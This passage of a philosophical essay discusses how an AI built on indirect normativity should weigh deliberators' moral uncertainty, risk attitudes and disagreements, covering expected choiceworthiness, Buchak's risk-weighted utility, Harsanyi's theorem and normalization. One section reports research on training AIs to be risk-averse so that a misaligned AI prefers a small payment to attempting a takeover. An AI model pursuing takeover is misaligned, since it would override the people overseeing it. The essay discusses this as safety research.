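This account suits indirect normativity, since the deliberators are already supposed to reason under nearly ideal conditions. But the results depend on which values a person starts out confident about. A human who has always been confident about the value of X lives should perhaps keep that value fixed when she starts to wonder about Y lives, and an inhabitant of Chorus who has always been confident about the value of Y lives should likewise keep that value fixed. Both could give the low and high views 50% each and make no mistakes in reasoning, yet the human's report would favour Y and the inhabitant's would favour X. Riedener accepts that comparisons may differ from person to person, and says that such people have credence in different versions of the same views. A designer still has to decide whose version the AI uses.

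Other philosophers look for the unit in the views themselves. Christian Tarsney, whose account Riedener discusses, holds that views with common content can share a unit. If two views agree about pleasure and differ only about beauty, pleasure can have the same value on both. This is plausible for that pair, but it doesn't settle the case of X and Y, which both value both kinds of life but disagree about the ratio. Jacob Ross suggests that a moral view could also determine how strongly we should feel about things, for instance how disappointed we should be if someone gets a hangnail. Riedener doubts that this captures a disagreement about value. If two people value everything in the same proportions but one feels everything more intensely, they seem to differ only in temperament. Designers could also impose a unit from outside, as variance normalization does by giving every view's scores the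 same spread.

Jennifer Rose Carr tries to avoid comparing theories in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020). Carr proposes that the deliberator divide her credence between hypotheses about value that don't amount to moral theories, and maximize expected value. Aboodi replies in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (2022) that justifying comparisons is a problem for other hypotheses too, but that Carr's method can still be put into practice. The example of X and Y supports the first part of this reply. Someone can wonder whether a Y life is worth 0.1 or 10 X lives without accepting any general theory of ethics, and she still needs a value for k.

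### Acting on the favourite view

Riedener quotes several philosophers who think moral theories share no common unit of value. Edward Gracely calls comparisons between theories "essentially meaningless". James Hudson imagines someone who is unsure whether pleasure or self-realization is the only good. She is certain that one of the two is worthless, so she can't believe in an exchange rate between them. Broome says that averaging total well-being with well-being per person is like averaging a distance with a speed.

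A common response is to act on the view with the highest credence, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. It needs no common unit, and an unlikely view can't dominate the decision, however large its numbers are. It also satisfies the adapted version of Harsanyi's theorem. But it ignores the stakes. With credences of 51% and 49%, the AI would follow the likelier view even if the options were nearly equal on that view and the chosen one were catastrophic on the other. An AI that shapes the whole future would then be staking everything on a view that the deliberator thinks has a 49% chance of being wrong.

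The rule also depends on how she divides up her views. Suppose the community view comes in two versions, one giving more weight to families and the other to neighbours, and she has 30% credence in each. Both versions rank Garden above Stars, but the discovery view, at 40%, is now her favourite, so the AI chooses Stars. She could avoid this by adding up, for each option, her credence in the views that rank it first. This is close to My Favourite Option, another rule that MacAskill and Ord reject. Here it would choose Garden, at 60%, but it still doesn't account for how much better Garden is.

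Riedener argues that scepticism about units doesn't even support My Favourite Theory. If the values are incomparable, the natural conclusion is that options on which the views disagree can't be ranked. It would be odd to ignore values instead and look only at probabilities. But refusing to rank such options also has absurd results. Suppose a deliberator has 99% credence that all animals' welfare matters and 1% that only human welfare does. She can either give a million mammals long and happy lives while one person has a hangnail, or spare the person the hangnail while the mammals live in agony. Given her credences, the happy lives are surely better, although one view disagrees. Riedener concludes that at least some comparisons between views must hold.

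My Favourite Theory gives the same verdict in this case, since the 99% view is also the one with the highest credence. So the example is a much stronger objection to refusing to rank the options than to My Favourite Theory. The case with credences of 51% and 49% is a better test of that theory, but it assumes that one view's stakes can be larger than another's, which a sceptic denies. Most people probably find a rough comparison easier to accept here than the sceptic's denial.

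Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that, on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty has pathological results. A designer can at least keep expected choiceworthiness defined by asking the deliberator for a finite list of views with finite scores. But then she has to decide which views to leave out, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a credence of zero.

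### How an unlikely view takes over

Once the AI takes stakes into account, a view that the deliberator hardly believes can decide everything. Suppose she has 99% credence in views on which Garden is 50 points better than Chorus. The remaining 1% goes to a view that counts every brief merger of minds as a new person and puts Chorus 10,000 points ahead. On average, Garden gains 49.5 points from the likely views and Chorus gains 100 from the unlikely one, so the AI chooses Chorus. A view with credence p gets its way whenever its gap D and the gap d on the other views satisfy

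$$p\,D > (1 - p)\,d$$

At a credence of 1%, the gap has to be more than 99 times as large. This is a form of fanaticism, in which a tiny probability determines the choice because the stakes are enormous.

Moral views can produce gaps that big. Reducing Suffering mentions the possibility that a mind's moral weight grows with the square of its number of neurons, or exponentially. On the more extreme versions, one human with 0.00001% more neurons than everyone else would matter more than all other humans combined. A deliberator can't easily protect the AI from such views by giving them very low credence, because she can always describe another with larger stakes. And if she represents an absolute ban on lying by an infinite penalty, any nonzero credence in the ban outweighs every finite consideration.

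Whether a view's stakes count as enormous also depends on the unit. In the earlier example with X and Y, if X is the unit, the high view puts Y ahead by 9 and the low view puts X ahead by 0.9. The AI then prefers Y when the deliberator's credence in the high view exceeds 1 in 11, about 9%. If Y is the unit, the high view puts Y ahead by 0.9 and the low view puts X ahead by 9, so her credence has to exceed 10 in 11, about 91%. If the possible ratios are 1,000 and 0.001 instead of 10 and 0.1, the thresholds become roughly 0.1% and 99.9%. A designer who finds that an unlikely view is determining the AI's choices should therefore first check whether the choice of unit is responsible.

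For the same reason, it isn't enough to know the ratio by which each view favours an option. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* describes a case in which hedonism (the view that only pleasure and pain matter) has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, work on animal welfare does 500 times as much good as work on global health. If it is false, work on global health does 1,000 times as much good as work on animal welfare, which gives global health the higher expected value. But animal welfare would have the higher expected value if the amounts at stake when hedonism is false were small enough, even with the same ratio.

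### Hedging twice

Averaging over moral views is a kind of hedging. The AI gives up some value according to the view the deliberator thinks most likely, to do better if that view is wrong. If she hedges before she reports and the AI then averages over several deliberators, the AI may count the same doubt twice.

Suppose four deliberators score Garden and Stars. Three are certain of the community view and one is certain of the discovery view. The AI averages their scores, which gives the community view a weight of 75%. Garden gets 72.5 and Stars 67.5, so the AI chooses Garden.

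Now the three in the majority notice that one of their equally careful colleagues disagrees. Each lowers her credence in the community view to 75% and reports scores that average over both views. The fourth stays certain. When the AI averages the four reports, the community view's weight is

$$0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$$

Garden now gets about 66.9 and Stars about 73.1, and the AI switches to Stars. The fourth deliberator's opinion counts once in her own report and again in everyone else's. She also gains influence by being stubborn. If she too had responded to the disagreement by moving to 75% for the community view, that view's final weight would have stayed at 75%.

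The AI can therefore average scores that are already averages, as long as it doesn't count the same doubt at both stages. If it is unsure where one deliberator's reflection will end, it can safely average her possible final reports, even if each of them is hedged. Double counting can also happen if she lowers her score for Stars because it would be a bad outcome on one of her views, and the AI then lowers it again because the scores for Stars vary so much. Whether either of them should be averse to moral risk is a separate question.

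Full reports make double hedging easier to avoid. The designer could ask each deliberator for every view's scores and for the credences she holds before considering her colleagues' disagreement. The AI would then account for the disagreement only once. This may be unrealistic for people who have talked to each other for centuries, since they can hardly say what they would have thought alone. It seems better to let the members of such a group respond to each other until their credences settle, and then use the credences they share, if any.

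Full reports also help the AI to compare people's units. In one of Riedener's examples, Albert believes that only pleasure matters, while Lydia believes that equality matters too. The simplest assumption is that they agree about the value of pleasure and disagree only about equality. The AI can then match their scores for pleasure, but only if Albert and Lydia report a separate score for each value instead of a single total.

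The word "credence" has two meanings, which makes double hedging easy to overlook. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, use it mainly for the share of a population that supports a moral theory, but note that it can also express one person's confidence. A designer who accounts for individual confidence and then weights the results by population share needs to check that the two steps don't count the same disagreement twice.

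Szabo and Modgil mainly propose adjusting credences in ethical theories to the situation, and even to the action being evaluated. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many people may need if the blockade continues. The robot has little time and computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil would therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism, which depends on such forecasts, when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

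Szabo and Modgil show that with such adjustments the AI may choose an option that scores worse under every theory. For example, suppose two theories have equal credence. Option A scores 2 under the first and 10 under the second, and option B scores 1 and 9, so A is better under both. If the AI cuts the second theory's credence to a tenth for A only, and rescales the credences to add up to 100%, A's average falls to about 2.7 while B's is still 5. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses in the combined data, and they don't think it is necessarily a flaw. For an AI that maximizes a utility function, it seems a serious one, because A and B no longer have scores on the same scale. The AI can handle unreliable forecasts better in P(w | a), its probabilities for the worlds an action may lead to. If the robot doubts its forecast, it should give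 more probability to the blockade ending soon, which makes the insulin less valuable without lowering the robot's credence in utilitarianism.

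## Whose attitude to risk the scale carries

In a standard gamble between F (the flourishing future) and E (extinction), M (the middling future) can get a high score merely because the deliberator dislikes taking chances. An AI that treats such a score as a measure of value will misjudge other gambles.

### Curved utility and dislike of risk

Many people would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Economists usually explain this with a curved utility function: the first $40 improves someone's life more than the next $60 would. If nothing has a utility of 0, $40 has 0.6 and $100 has 1, the gamble's expected utility is only 0.5. Someone who takes the $40 therefore avoids risk with money but still maximizes expected utility. A deliberator's scale should include this kind of curvature. If she thinks a second billion flourishing people would add less value than the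 first, her scores should reflect that.

Someone can also dislike risk in utility itself. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine Nate and Kate, who each value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The mediocre restaurant takes reservations, while the popular one offers a 50% chance of a table. Nate tries the popular restaurant, and Kate books a table at the mediocre one. They agree on the values and the probabilities, so expected utility theory cannot explain why they choose differently.

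The philosopher Lara Buchak adds a third ingredient. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017), she summarizes her theory of risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two possible results, the rule is

$$REU = u(\text{worse}) + r(p)\,\big[u(\text{better}) - u(\text{worse})\big]$$

where p is the chance of the better result. The risk function r starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives an even chance of an improvement a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

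With more than two results, the calculation starts from the worst one and adds each improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. Buchak's example is a job at a start-up with a 20% chance of a result worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the 4 from a dull but stable job. But if r(p) = p², it is worth

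$$1 + 0.8^2 \times 3 + 0.3^2 \times 2 + 0.01^2 \times 1 \approx 3.10$$

and the stable job is much better. (This particular r has a simple interpretation. It values a gamble at the average you would get by drawing from it twice and keeping the worse result.)

The theory can explain a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If nothing scores 0 and $1 million scores 1, then under expected utility the first preference requires $5 million to score less than 1.1, and the second requires it to score more than 1.1. With r(p) = p², any score for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 fits both preferences.

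Caution about money is common. In experiments by Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition. These results alone don't show whether participants had curved utility functions or disliked risk in utility itself. But no prize exceeded $3.85 in the lowest-stakes version, and the third dollar is unlikely to matter much less to anyone than the first.

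### How the hidden attitude misleads the AI

A deliberator with r(p) = p² might value E at 0, M at 0.49, a somewhat better future N at 0.64, and F at 1. The designer asks her what chance of F, with E as the alternative, would be as good as M, and what chance would be as good as N. A gamble with a 70% chance of F is worth 0.7² = 0.49 to her, so she answers 70% for M. She answers 80% for N because 0.8² = 0.64. The designer records 0.7 and 0.8 as the utilities of M and N.

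The AI now has to choose between N and an even gamble on F and M. According to the recorded scores, the gamble is worth 0.85 and N is worth 0.8, so the AI gambles. The deliberator would value the gamble at

$$0.49 + 0.5^2 \times (1 - 0.49) = 0.6175$$

and would therefore prefer N, at 0.64. Her answers contain a correction for the risk of extinction, but this gamble carries no such risk.

A designer who knows that the deliberator is cautious might have the AI apply r to the recorded scores. This makes the AI too cautious, because the scores already reflect her caution. If the AI must choose between M and a gamble with an 80% chance of F and a 20% chance of extinction, it values the gamble at 0.8² = 0.64 and M at 0.7, so it refuses the gamble. The deliberator would accept it, because M is worth only 0.49 to her.

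The consistency check based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would detect a problem here. But it would also press her to revise answers she has no reason to give up, since they all follow from one set of values and one attitude to risk. The check may miss the problem if the designer asks only about gambles between E and F, because her answers there look orderly.

The designer can separate value from caution by asking about gambles that all have the same probabilities. Let Remnant be a world in which a few villages survive, worth 0.05 to her. She is indifferent between an even gamble on N and E and an even gamble on M and Remnant, since both are worth 0.16. So improving the better result from M to N makes up for worsening the other from Remnant to E. If improving N to another world Q makes up for the same loss, the step from N to Q is as large as the step from M to N. The designer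 doesn't need to know r to compare these steps, because r(0.5) has the same effect in every gamble. After using a series of equal steps to fix the utilities, the designer can work out r from the deliberator's earlier answers. For example, M is worth 0.49 and she swapped it for a 70% chance of F, so r(0.7) = 0.49.

Buchak proves that this kind of separation is possible in general. Preferences that meet certain conditions, which are weaker than those for expected utility, determine a unique risk function, unique probabilities and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit.

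Separating how good a deliberator thinks an outcome is from her attitude to risk matters even more when there are several deliberators. A colleague who also values M at 0.49 but is neutral about risk would have a recorded score of 0.49 for M, while the cautious deliberator's is 0.7. They would seem to disagree about how good M is, and averaging their scores would treat the cautious deliberator's aversion to risk as a higher opinion of M.

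### Judging actions instead of worlds

The deliberators could instead score the AI's actions and settle the question of risk themselves. Christiano suggests this in the Arbital essay on indirect decision theory. Besides the function U, which scores worlds, he defines

$$U'(a) = \text{how good I would judge action } a \text{ to be after idealized reflection}$$

and has the AI choose the action with the highest expected U'. The deliberators would then decide how much a chance of extinction counts against an action, and also what probabilities to use and what it means for an action to bring about a world. Christiano thinks that U' may even be easier to define than U. Worlds are so vast that people might have to become very different before they could judge them, whereas actions are "close to home".

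In return, the deliberators have to understand what each action would lead to. Christiano doesn't consider this a big problem. They only need to be as wise as the AI, since their reasons for liking an action make no difference if the AI can't anticipate them. He also thinks anyone we would trust with the whole future should be able to work out the consequences of actions today.

What the deliberators know also matters. Suppose their reflection reveals how the even gamble on F and M would turn out. The cautious deliberator would then score the action at 1 if it leads to F and 0.49 if it leads to M. The AI doesn't know the outcome, so it expects a score of 0.745 and prefers the gamble to N. The deliberator's attitude to risk is lost because she never faced any risk. To preserve it, she would have to judge each action using only the evidence the AI has when it acts.

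How much she judges at once also matters. Suppose the AI can take a hundred independent gambles, each with an even chance of adding one point of value. With r(p) = p², she values each gamble at 0.25 points on its own, for a total of 25, but values all hundred together at about 47, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Judging actions one at a time would therefore make the AI far more cautious than she is. She should judge whole plans, but a plan for the far future is no more familiar to her than a whole world.

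The AI would still average over its uncertainty about what she would say, so the distances between her scores for actions must also be meaningful. Christiano cautions that a very capable AI probably won't work by scoring every possible action, since it also has to decide how to think. Maximizing the expected utility of worlds might be a useful principle for organizing such a system, and he leaves open whether maximizing U' could replace it.

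### Risk from moral doubt

Deliberators who are unsure about ethics face a second kind of risk. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, study someone who knows neither what will happen (empirical uncertainty) nor which view about value is right (normative uncertainty). They show that "maximize expected value" can mean several things for this person, depending on whether they average the value of an option, of its final result or of something in between.

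Their 2019 draft, *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, illustrates this with two options and two moral views that are equally likely to be right. Both views are risk-averse and value an even gamble between 4 and 0 at 1 instead of 2, as they would with the risk function r(p) = p². The first option has a certain result, which one view values at 4 and the other at 0. The second has an even chance of a result that both views value at 4 and a result that both value at 0.

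| Theory | What it averages | First option (moral risk) | Second option (empirical risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Each view's value for the option | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-post | Each view's value for the final result | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-ante | Each view's value for the whole gamble, including the moral doubt | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | Each view's value for the moral gamble that a known result presents | 1 | 2 |

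The standard theory is cautious about facts but neutral about moral doubt, even though the person is certain that caution is right. Dietrich and Jabarian's 2018 working paper, *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, conditionally defends the ex-ante theory because it adopts whatever risk attitudes the person believes correct and doesn't impose one of its own. The 2019 draft calls this attitude a natural default but doesn't choose between the four theories.

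All four agree on every option if and only if the deliberator is certain that the correct view evaluates gambles by the expected value of their results. The earlier formula for expected choiceworthiness assumed this. A deliberator with any doubt about it has to choose a theory as well as her credences.

This choice can affect what the AI does. The deliberator described earlier has 60% credence in the community view and 40% in the discovery view. Garden averages 68 and Stars 72, and Blend scores 65 on both views. If she is neutral about moral risk, the AI chooses Stars. If she applies r(p) = p² to her moral doubt, Garden falls to 60.8 and Stars to 64.8, while Blend stays at 65, so the AI chooses Blend. The AI can make this adjustment only if she reports each view's scores separately.

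### Matching AI agents to the people they serve

The risk attitude built into the scale need not be the deliberators' own, just as a doctor needn't order every test that an anxious patient would like. Clatterbuck and colleagues, crediting the philosopher Johanna Thoma, distinguish three positions on how an agent should take risks on a client's behalf. The agent may use any reasonable risk attitude, must use one that an outside standard prescribes, or must defer to the client's.

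The right position depends partly on the agent's role. Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference fits an AI that represents its user, for example by answering emails in the user's name. It is less clear what fits an AI that serves as a tool for getting good results. *Risk imposition by artificial agents* likewise argues that AIs standing in for individual human decision-makers should follow considered human judgments about risk, or at least let users set them to do so. But the benefits of deference can conflict. A saver who always insists on the safest investment will probably retire with much less money, which she may also want to avoid.

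Another question is whether people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose your financial adviser secretly bets your retirement savings and wins. If you are cautious only as a strategy for getting money, you have lost nothing, but if you value not having your savings at stake, the bet was bad for you even though it paid off. In indirect normativity, if the deliberators' caution is only a strategy, the designer can use their values with a different r. If they care about risk itself, the gamble is part of what they judge.

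An AI that shapes the whole future takes risks for everyone, not just for the deliberators it represents. Clatterbuck and colleagues report Buchak's proposal that someone who decides for several people, or for a person whose risk attitude is unknown, should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. If that attitude were r(p) = p², the AI would not give up M for less than a 70% chance of F, even if most people would accept a 50% chance. Buchak's rule protects cautious people from gambles they would reject, but it denies everyone else a good chance of a much better future.

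Deferring also requires reliable data. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones and that different methods of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results. Long reflection may remove some of these inconsistencies, but the deliberators' choices between worlds will always be hypothetical.

### Proposals for risk-averse AI

Recent proposals to make AI risk-averse mostly have a different purpose, which is to limit the damage if its goals turn out wrong. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to have the utility function

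$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-\alpha x}$$

over their own resources x, with α setting the degree of caution. A misaligned AI of this sort would rather accept a small payment than attempt a takeover that may fail. If α is 0.01 per dollar, it prefers a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. They don't recommend making α as large as possible, because an extremely cautious AI would rather steal a small sum with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

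This kind of risk aversion comes from how the AI's utility curves with resources, so the AI still maximizes expected utility. Thornley and MacAskill prefer it to theories like Buchak's. One advantage is that the AI's choices between given gains and losses don't depend on how rich it already is, which makes it easier to judge during training whether it chose correctly.

Training can produce some of this behaviour. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a language model on low-stakes gambles and found that its caution partly extended to astronomical stakes. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to behave as if they had been given a written description of a risk-averse character. When the question format changed, the best versions of two Qwen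 models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. The advantage didn't hold for the two Gemma models, and the larger one was too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of caution.

In the Gemma models, the caution also transferred to choices about computing time and, more weakly, to choices about saving lives. Such transfer would be a problem under indirect normativity, where the designer might want an AI that is cautious about acquiring resources but uses the deliberators' scores for worlds unchanged. If the AI is also cautious in choosing between worlds, it adds its own risk attitude to the deliberators'.

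Other methods focus on the worst results. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to do better on the prompts that tend to produce the worst answers. A common measure is conditional value at risk, the average of a fixed share of the worst results. If that share is 10%, the measure corresponds to a risk function that stays at zero until p reaches 0.9. An AI that used it to choose between worlds would rank a 90% chance of F and a 10% chance of extinction no higher than certain extinction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model whose risk aversion can change at the time of use. A designer could use something similar to change an AI's attitude to risk after the deliberators reach a verdict, although choosing cautious text is much simpler than choosing between futures.

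### The case for plain expected utility

Defenders of expected utility can say that the cautious deliberator's rule is inconsistent over time. Suppose there is an 89% chance that the AI will get M whatever it does. Otherwise, it will have to choose between M and a gamble with a 10-in-11 chance of F and a 1-in-11 chance of extinction. At the start, a plan to gamble offers an 89% chance of M, a 10% chance of F and a 1% chance of extinction. With r(p) = p², this plan is worth about 0.485, so she prefers the plan to choose M, which is worth 0.49. But if the AI does have to choose, the gamble alone is worth about 0.83, and she wants the AI to take it.

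An AI that applied her rule afresh at each step would end up following the plan she rejected. If it foresaw this, it would accept a slightly worse version of M, worth 0.487, to avoid facing the choice, and so lose value it could have kept by choosing M. An expected utility maximizer never has this problem, because a part of the plan that stays the same either way doesn't affect its choice.

The AI could instead adopt the best plan at the start and stick to it. Machines may be better at this than people, but the AI's later gambles with M would then have to depend on chances that no longer exist. Buchak argues that no argument from sure losses or missed gains shows that only expected utility maximizers are rational. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak agrees that maximizing expected utility is enough for rational preferences and denies only that rationality requires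 it.

Defenders also point out that someone who maximizes expected utility does better in the long run, since luck evens out over many gambles. This is a good reason not to apply r to each small choice, as the hundred gambles showed. The argument is much weaker for a gamble that risks extinction, because that gamble can't be repeated.

Another defence counts the risk as part of the outcome. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* lists this as one of three responses to the Allais pattern, along with giving up expected utility and calling the preferences irrational. A world includes its history, so the deliberator could score F and M lower when they come about through a gamble. Subtracting 0.1275 from each would lower the average for the even gamble from 0.745 to 0.6175, the value she gives it. But she might need a different deduction for every gamble that could lead to a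 world, and then the designer could no longer predict her other choices from a few simple questions. This approach makes most sense if she really thinks that a gamble makes the resulting world worse.

For a designer, the best argument for plain expected utility is probably that it is easier to build and check. But the deliberators can decide whether that convenience is worth giving up their caution, as long as the designer records their values and risk functions separately. If they keep their caution, the designer loses a standard reason for adding their utilities together, because Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the deliberators and the AI all maximize expected utility.

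## Rescaling and adding the verdicts of deliberators who disagree

The delegation chain left open how the AI should combine possible delegates who disagree. Christiano and colleagues start from expected utility as a random member of the group would evaluate it. If the AI draws member i with probability qᵢ, a world's score is

$$U(w) = \sum_i q_i\,u_i(w)$$

This is a weighted average of the members' scores, so it needs a common unit, as did averaging over one deliberator's possible verdicts. Since each qᵢ multiplies a utility function, doubling someone's share of the group has the same effect as doubling all their scores. The designer also has to decide whom to count. Many of the possible delegates are versions of the same person, and Christiano's 2012 community could include copies. If 900 of 1,000 members are versions of one woman that differ only in what they ate for breakfast, she has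 90% of the weight.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known reason for adding utilities at all is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which the discussion of moral uncertainty applied to moral views. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for people. As before, every ranking of gambles, including the overall one that the AI will use, must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the overall ranking must respect unanimity. Here it must also strictly prefer a gamble if at least one deliberator does and the others rank it at least as high. (Economists call the requirement about unanimity the Pareto condition.) The overall utility function is then a weighted sum:

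$$U(w) = \sum_i a_i\,u_i(w) + b, \qquad a_i > 0$$

To see why, suppose there are two deliberators, Ines and Omar, and each gamble is described by two numbers, her expected utility and his. If two gambles have the same pair of numbers, both deliberators are indifferent between them, so the gambles must tie in the overall ranking. Overall utility therefore depends only on the pair. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides between two gambles. Ines's expected utility for the toss is halfway between her values for the two gambles, and so is Omar's between his. The overall ranking also follows expected utility, so overall utility must be halfway between its two values as well. With a biased coin, all three utilities lie the same fraction of the way between their values for the two gambles. Only a linear function of the two numbers has this property, so overall utility is a weighted sum of them, and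 the Pareto condition makes the weights positive.

The argument implies that the AI can't give a world extra credit for being a compromise. Suppose one world is worth 1 to Ines and 0 to Omar, another is worth 0 to her and 1 to him, and a third, the compromise, is worth 0.5 to each. A coin toss between the first two worlds also gives each of them an expected 0.5. The AI must therefore treat the compromise and the coin toss as equally good, although the toss leaves one of them with nothing they value. Greaves notes that critics have questioned whether an impartial ranking should satisfy the conditions of expected utility, and that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles. These objections are weaker here than in the usual setting, where the utilities describe how well people's own lives go, because Ines and Omar are judging worlds and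 can give a low score to any world whose inhabitants are very unequal.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that an overall ranking that violates the Pareto condition only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. Other economists have extended the theorem to people who cannot rank everything. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) credits Danan, Gajdos and Tallon with studying groups whose members each have a set of utility functions, as does the deliberator who could not rank Garden and Stars.

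The theorem does not determine the weights for people either, so Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls the rules that Harsanyi derived "weighted utilitarian". The designer needs another argument to choose the weights, and choosing them is the same problem as choosing a unit for each deliberator.

### What the sum adds up

Harsanyi thought his theorem supplied a missing defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem is about von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which represent how people rank gambles. Nobody had shown that these also measure well-being. Weymark developed the objection, and according to Greaves most writers on the subject side with him and Sen.

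Suppose well-being has its own scale, and each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One outcome gives two people well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first has more total well-being (100 versus 72), but the second has more total utility (12 versus 10). An overall ranking could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still place the second outcome above the first, which a utilitarian would reject.

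Greaves replies by doubting the example's assumption that well-being had a definite scale before anyone thought about gambles. Early utilitarians could say which of two lives went better, but in her view their words didn't settle how much better. Harsanyi could therefore use gambles to define how much better, and then ask whether utilitarianism, understood this way, was true. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Her reply concerns only distances on one person's scale and doesn't provide a unit that two people share.

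Others have tried to close the gap. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he found their proposal lacking on normative grounds. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) compares von Neumann-Morgenstern utility with Alt's utility, a scale based on how people compare the sizes of steps between outcomes. The two scales coincide in a setting where a utilitarian theorem holds for each. The paper traces this result to one of Harsanyi's axioms, which is much stronger than it looks, so the result supports Harsanyi less than it may seem to.

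A designer mostly doesn't need to settle this argument. The AI will use the scale to choose between gambles, so it needs utilities derived from gambles, whether or not they measure well-being. The dispute matters if the deliberators describe distances in some other way, such as with ratings or phrases like "much better", because Harsanyi's theorem then gives no reason to add up their scores.

### Scaling by the best and worst worlds

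A simple way to fix the units is to give each deliberator's worst world a score of 0 and their best world a score of 1:

$$\tilde{u}_i(w) = \frac{u_i(w) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}$$

This is range normalization. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that normalizing everyone's utilities this way and adding them is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of conditions. The conditions are weakened versions of those in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings has all of a short list of attractive properties. One of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes the group's ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens explain that their main change is to let the group's ranking respond to how intense people's preferences are. Whether Ines prefers x to y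 more strongly than Omar prefers y to x can be seen only from how they compare x and y with other options.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) illustrates this with an example by Pearce. Four of five children prefer x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to y, which gives each of them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness and prefers y, which cures it, to x, which does not. To compare the strengths of these preferences, we can add outcomes in which one of the other four children dies. For each of those four, death then scores 0 and 1,001 toys score 1. If one toy is worth 0.001, x totals 4 and y totals 4 × 0.999 + 1 = 4.996, so y ranks higher.

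Peitler and Schlag prove that there are two ways to define "best" and "worst", depending on which of Arrow's assumptions one relaxes. If preferences about unavailable outcomes must not count, the range from worst to best covers only the available options. If removing an option must never change how the remaining ones compare, the range covers every possible outcome in the setting. When x and y are the only options in Pearce's example, only the range covering every outcome works. With the narrower range, each of the four children has a range of one toy, and x wins by 4 to 1.

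### Equal say and variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for using the variance instead of the range. Variance measures how widely a deliberator's scores spread around their average, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation σ. If m(w) is the weight given to world w, with all the weights adding up to 1, then

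$$\tilde{u}_i(w) = \frac{u_i(w) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \sum_w m(w)\,\big(u_i(w) - \mu_i\big)^2$$

where μᵢ is the deliberator's average score, using the same weights. Subtracting the average has no effect on the AI's choices, but dividing by σᵢ does.

The argument for variance normalization rests on a "principle of equal say", which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues state mainly for moral views. It holds that views with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. They think range normalization violates this principle. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer at her door asks where her family is. The absolutist view puts almost every option at one end or the other of its scale. Range normalization therefore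 makes a single lie as bad on that view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian view, so Sophie must tell the murderer the truth. One absolutist among a hundred deliberators could control the AI in the same way.

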